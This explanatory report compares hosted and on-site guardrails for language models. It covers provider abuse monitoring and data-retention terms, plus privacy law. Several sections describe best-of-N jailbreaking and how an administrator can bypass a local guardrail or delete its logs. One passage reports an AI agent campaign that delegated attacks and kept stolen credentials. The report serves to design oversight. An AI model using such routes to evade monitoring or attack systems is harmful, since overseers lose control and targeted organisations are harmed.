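Its successor, LionGuard 2, runs on a government platform called AI Guardian. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) measured its F1 at 88.1% on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a Singaporean test. Bedrock scored 69.6%, Azure 66.0% and Llama Guard 3 8B 55.2%. Azure does far better here than on the university's rules because the test covers general harms such as hate. LionGuard 2 had an advantage because its developers trained it on the same categories that RabakBench uses. In Tamil it scored 66.6%,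 behind Google's service and Llama Guard 4.

Most of the benefit came from training on local text. The same design averaged an F1 of 45.3% when Tan and colleagues trained it only on public English datasets, 80.3% with only Singaporean comments, and 81.5% with both. The full training set had 26,207 texts. Tan and colleagues labelled them using three language models, chosen from six because they agreed best with a panel of human annotators.

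LionGuard 2's classifier takes up only 3.2 MB and runs on a CPU, but it depends on a hosted OpenAI embedding model, so the text has to leave the site. Replacing that model with the small open Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B cut the Singlish score from 88.1% to 61.4%. The comparison in the other three languages is doubtful because Qwen's scores are identical to those of a Cohere model, which suggests a copying mistake.

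For a site with private data, a better option is Llama Guard 3 8B fine-tuned on Singaporean text, which the team tried in an early experiment. It scored 89.8% on the Singlish test, slightly higher than the version with OpenAI's embeddings. Training took 16 hours on one A100, compared with about a minute on a CPU for the small classifier.

### What local rules and training cost

Writing a policy is the cheaper way to start, provided the guard can use it. Bloomberg's results suggest that pasting new rules into a guard with fixed categories helps little, so the organisation would need a model that reads its policy at run time. The policy may also be long. Policies in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, average 16 to 33 rules, depending on the difficulty level.

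A bank can also have a second copy of its assistant's model review the assistant's work. In the simulated retail bank in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), this cut violations by 33% without increasing refusals of legitimate requests. One model followed the policy best when it had a reviewer, but ranked last when models had to search for the policy. A bank should therefore test the exact setup it plans to use.

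Most of the cost is expert time. Lawyers or compliance staff have to define terms such as "financial advice" precisely enough for annotators to agree on them. If three people each label 10,000 requests, spending 30 seconds on each, the work takes 250 hours in total.

A smaller organisation could use Kang and colleagues' method and have a local model write ten requests for each rule. Fifty rules would give 250 violations and 250 acceptable requests, which one expert could check in a few days. A recall of 80% on the 250 violations would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The organisation should also add ordinary messages from its own staff to estimate the false alarm rate.

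Training on local cases can improve detection much more than editing a prompt, as in the Singapore results. But it can also weaken a guard on broader questions, as Chen found, so each new version needs a general safety test. When a regulator changes a rule, someone has to relabel the affected examples, even if retraining takes only a minute.

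## Who monitors when sensitive data stay on site

An organisation that replaces a hosted model with a local one loses the provider's misuse monitoring and has to do its own. But it can check every message, including those it could not show to an outside reviewer. US health privacy law, the GDPR and the EU AI Act do not require local hosting, so the choice to host locally usually depends on contracts, the kind of misuse the organisation expects, and whether anyone has time to read the alerts.

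Customers can also choose between a hosted service with the provider's normal monitoring and one with less monitoring to protect privacy. Microsoft documents both for the models it sells through its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's.

### What Microsoft stores and who reads it

Azure has two separate safety systems. A filter checks each prompt and answer immediately and can block it. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns in a customer's use over time. Microsoft describes four steps:

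1. Classifiers label harmful prompts and answers and rate their severity.
2. Algorithms score the customer's pattern of use. Frequent, severe content raises the score, as do repeated jailbreak attempts, which suggest intent.
3. Software, including language models, reviews some of the flagged text. If it isn't confident enough or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the text instead.
4. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers who don't, or whose abuse is severe.

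The automated review doesn't store text. For human review, Microsoft keeps prompts and answers in a separate store, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. Employees can open only text that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval, work on secured computers and look up items by request number. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

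It is less clear how long Microsoft keeps the text. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) quotes terms under which Azure stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. A reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's support forum, gives the same figure, but Microsoft's current data-privacy terms do not specify a period. Customers who need a firm limit should get one from Microsoft in writing.

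Microsoft enforces its own code of conduct but not its customers' rules, so even a hospital or bank with full monitoring needs its own guardrail to enforce those rules.

### Which Azure customers can reduce the monitoring

Microsoft lets customers apply for modified abuse monitoring if a Microsoft account team manages their account or they belong to an eligible programme, and says some advanced models may have stricter criteria. A small clinic that buys Azure online may not qualify, even if its data are very sensitive.

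Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops storing the customer's text for abuse review, and its employees no longer read any of that text. Automated review can continue as each prompt arrives. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. The real-time filter also stays on, because turning it off requires separate approval. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

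A customer can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking the Azure portal for an entry called ContentLogging with the value "false". If the entry is missing, storage is still on. The exemption doesn't cover features that store text for other purposes, such as saved message histories, although customers can delete those themselves.

| | Azure, normal monitoring | Azure, modified monitoring | Local model |
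|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored for abuse review | By Microsoft | None | Only what the organisation logs |
| Automated search for misuse | Microsoft | Microsoft, as prompts arrive | Only if the organisation sets it up |
| People who can read flagged text | Microsoft employees and the organisation's staff | The organisation's staff | The organisation's staff |
| Who can cut off access | Microsoft or the organisation | Microsoft or the organisation | The organisation |

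### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs by choosing Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention. Zero Data Retention also stops the API from saving answers for later use.

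OpenAI's Zero Data Retention doesn't cover uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning. Even when it applies, encrypted results from processing a prompt can stay on OpenAI's GPU machines for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them.

OpenAI can withdraw these privacy options for particular models and customers with written notice. Under one replacement arrangement, it keeps the content in encrypted logs that staff read only if the law requires it. Under another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that OpenAI's classifiers flag. A hospital that builds a service around zero retention should therefore plan for the terms to change.

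Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar default retention period of 30 days for text sent through its API. If a classifier flags the text as a violation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced stricter terms for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models. The company keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including when customers use the models through another company's cloud. Zero-retention agreements still cover older Claude models. Anthropic also offers some organisations temporary zero retention with Fable for internal applications.

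| Models | Normal retention | Privacy option |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure models | No period in current terms, 30 days in earlier ones | No storage or human review for approved customers |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Up to 30 days | Content left out of logs for approved customers |
| Older Anthropic models | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Zero retention by agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some customers |

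Models in the same cloud can come with different terms. Microsoft classes Anthropic's models on Azure as non-Microsoft products that it has not evaluated. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an Azure customer with zero retention must create a separate subscription to use the covered models. An exemption that Microsoft has granted a bank for GPT models may therefore not cover Claude.

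### Misuse that no single message reveals

Anthropic keeps the text because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

Suppose a guard blocks 90% of these attempts, independently of one another. An attacker who sends 20 variations has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the system counts each user's blocked attempts and suspends the user after three, the attacker succeeds only if at least one of the first three gets through. The chance falls to 27% (1 − 0.9³), even though the guard is no better at judging individual messages.

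A local site can set up this rule itself with only the user's name, the time and the verdict for each message. It may do this better than a provider, because it knows which employee is behind each account.

A person's purpose can also be hard to see when their questions are spread over several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A systems administrator might ask the same questions for good reasons. A reviewer has to see both conversations and know the person's job to judge the questions.

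No single target can see the whole of an attack campaign spread across many organisations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A provider that hosts several of the accounts involved might link them, but a hospital with a local model would see at most the activity on its own systems.

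### How local hosting can weaken oversight

Local guardrails often use a smaller judge, which loses little on short texts with clear policies but more on disguised requests and long reasoning.

Updates also reach local sites more slowly. A provider that learns of a new attack can change its classifiers for all its customers at once, but a local site has to hear about the attack, obtain a new guard or new examples, and test them.

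Not having an outside team to monitor use may matter most when someone inside the organisation misuses the model. The administrator of a local model can often send requests straight to it, bypassing the guardrail, and may be able to delete the logs. With a hosted model, the provider still receives those requests and can contact someone else in the organisation.

A local site can recreate some of this independence. It can send a copy of the log to a department that doesn't run the model and store it where the administrators can't change it. Anthropic similarly records its reviewers' access to customer text in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The site can also block all access to the model except through the guardrail. A hospital with one AI specialist will find it harder to separate oversight from running the model.

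### More coverage can outweigh a weaker judge

When privacy rules keep some messages from a judge, its real recall falls, just as it does when checks come late. Suppose a hosted judge has 90% recall, but privacy rules let it check only 60% of an organisation's messages. If harm is equally common in the other 40%, the judge catches 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of all harmful messages. A local judge with 75% recall that checks every message catches 75%.

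The next table applies these assumed figures to 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. Another assumption is that the hosted judge wrongly flags 1% of safe messages and the local judge 3%.

| Checks | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted judge on the permitted 60% | 54 | 59 |
| Local judge on everything | 75 | 297 |
| Local judge on everything, hosted judge also on the permitted 60% | 84 to 88.5 | 297 to 355 |

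The lower figures in the last row assume that the two judges' verdicts overlap as much as possible, and the higher figures assume that their errors are independent. Using both judges catches the most harm in either case, so an organisation that is allowed to send part of its traffic off site doesn't have to choose between them.

The hosted judge does better on its own if it receives more than 83% of the harmful messages (75 / 90). This could happen even if it receives only 60% of the traffic. For example, if employees misuse the assistant mostly for things unrelated to patients, 90 of the 100 harmful messages might be in the traffic that may be sent to the hosted judge, and it would catch 81 of them.

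The assumed 15-point gap in recall may also be too wide or too narrow. In Zentropi's comparison, the gap between GPT-5.4 and the company's own open model was only five points. These figures also can't be used as detection rates for a provider's abuse monitoring, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic don't give any in their terms. On site, actual coverage can also drop below 100% when the guard is overloaded.

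### What staff can do with a complete log

An organisation that hosts its own guardrail can choose which messages people review, whereas Microsoft reviews only a sample of the flagged ones. The organisation can also write rules for its own work and test the live system at any time by having staff send known violations through it.

Reviewing randomly chosen traffic measures recall more slowly than planted tests do, but it can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to plant. In the example above, the local judge passes 9,628 messages, of which 25 are harmful, or one in 385. A reviewer who reads 400 of them at random should expect to find only about one miss.

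The local judge raises 372 alarms, correct and false, per 10,000 messages. Reviewing them takes staff about six hours at one minute each. If nobody reviews them, the guard can still block messages, but the organisation won't learn about the guard's mistakes or notice an employee who keeps trying after being blocked.

A complete log also creates a privacy risk, because it gathers patients' details and employees' questions in one place. The site could keep the user, time and verdict for every message but store the text only for flagged messages and a random 5% of the rest. It would then store about 850 texts per 10,000 messages. Staff could still count repeated violations, but they could not read most of the earlier conversation.

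### What the law requires

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that process it for them. It allows outside processing under a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI offers one that doesn't cover live web search but lets approved customers send patient data to eligible services, even under some arrangements where OpenAI retains the data. Anthropic also offers such agreements, with separate conditions for its covered models.

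HIPAA's security rule requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, whether local or hosted, and to review those records regularly. It doesn't require a person to review each AI answer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category with stricter conditions. An organisation can use an outside processor if it has a legal basis, a suitable contract and adequate security, and if any transfer outside the EEA meets further conditions. Where a hosted service processes data can depend on its settings. With a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process prompts in any region where the model runs, even though it stores data in the geography the customer chose. An EU "DataZone" deployment keeps processing within EU member states.

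OpenAI's regional option for Europe covers both data storage and processing, and requires one of the reduced-retention arrangements. In the UK and Canada, OpenAI offers regional storage but not regional processing, so a British hospital that selects the UK can't assume that the model runs there.

The GDPR also applies to a local guardrail's log. The organisation should collect no more than it needs, limit how long it keeps the text, and tell employees that it monitors their messages. The regulation gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but blocking a chat message would rarely have such effects.

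The EU AI Act has the most direct rules on human oversight and logs, but they apply only to high-risk systems. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) explains that clinical AI counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act also lists uses such as emergency triage, exam grading, recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. An assistant that only helps staff draft emails would normally fall outside these rules.

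Developers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they work, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A hospital that relied on a provider's 30-day logs would not meet the six-month minimum, so it needs its own records even if it uses a hosted model.

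The Act's original 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. An organisation should check which dates now apply to its system.

None of these laws requires local hosting. National rules, research agreements or contracts with clients can be stricter, and rules on classified information often are.

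Local hosting also doesn't prevent every privacy breach. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital model, fine-tuned on old discharge summaries, that inserts one patient's name and phone number into another patient's note. The data stay on site, but the wrong people may read them. An output check could look for names and numbers that don't belong to the current patient.

### The provider's monitor on the customer's storage

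Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced systems that search for patterns across requests without letting their employees read the text. These systems are meant for customers who use hosted models but can't accept the usual data retention.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, where OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and can use them to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the data in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

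Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that the company developed with more than 100 customers. The system analyses a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's own reviewers, who have to look up the prompts and answers in their own storage because the alert files contain neither. The system entered public beta in November, and Pogorelec reports that it works through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come.

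Under this arrangement, the provider supplies the pattern detection and the customer's own staff do the human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs people to handle the alerts. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a small law firm may not.

Neither system would suit an organisation whose text can't leave its building, because the prompts still go to a hosted model and the storage Anthropic names is in commercial clouds. The monitoring is also designed to catch serious misuse in general, so it wouldn't detect a breach of a hospital's prescribing rules. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own hardware gets neither service, though it could copy the design by having a separate team run the monitor.

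### Confidential computing

Encryption with the customer's own keys protects stored text, but a monitor has to decrypt the text to examine it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the text at that point too. A typical check works like this:

1. The provider's server loads the judge into a protected area of memory, which the chip encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
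3. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved. This step is called remote attestation.
4. If they match, the customer sends the text in a form that only the protected program can decrypt.
5. The program returns a verdict and deletes the text.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods can support strong guardrails without routine human access to people's data. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, appeals and incidents. Every update changes the fingerprint, so the customer has to approve each new version or trust someone else to do it. If a customer disputes a verdict, the provider can't examine the text unless the customer shares it.

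The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, whose output could reveal private details. Attestation shows which program is running, but not how well it detects harm. The text also leaves the site, which some contracts may forbid even if it is encrypted.

### Removing names before outside review

A site could instead remove identifying details and send the rest to a stronger judge. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that HIPAA gives two ways to establish that health information is no longer identifiable. An expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small, or the organisation can remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of any way the remaining information could identify someone.

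European law is harder to satisfy by replacing names with codes. The text generally still falls under the GDPR, because someone may be able to link it to a person. For example, a rare diagnosis combined with a hospital and a date could identify a patient.

Automatic redaction also misses some identifiers, and these misses add up. If the software finds 99% of identifiers and each message contains five, it fully redacts about 95% of messages (0.99⁵). Out of 10,000 such messages, about 490 would leave the site with at least one identifier still in them.

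Stricter redaction reduces that number but can remove facts the judge needs. A judge can't tell whether a dose of ibuprofen is dangerous if the software has deleted any mention of the patient's kidney disease. Redaction therefore suits checks for jailbreaks or abusive language better than checks of medical advice. For medical advice, the site could rewrite difficult cases as invented examples and have outside experts judge those.

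### A frontier model on site

Some developers also supply their large models for local use. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware that can run in a customer's own data centre without an internet connection. An organisation with such a system could use the same model both as its assistant and as a judge with full coverage.

Most small sites can't afford the hardware to run a very large model themselves. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB for its weights at 4 bits each, which takes seven 80 GB cards before any working memory. Renting machines is cheaper, but the data then leave the site. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* covers one such option, in which customers run open models on dedicated Azure machines.

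A larger local judge may detect more harmful content, but it doesn't restore the provider's monitoring. On an air-gapped site, the developer receives no alerts and can't see attacks or correct the judge remotely. The organisation could bring in outside testers with the necessary clearance once or twice a year. The testers would run new attacks through the live guardrail, inspect the logs on site and take away only the counts.
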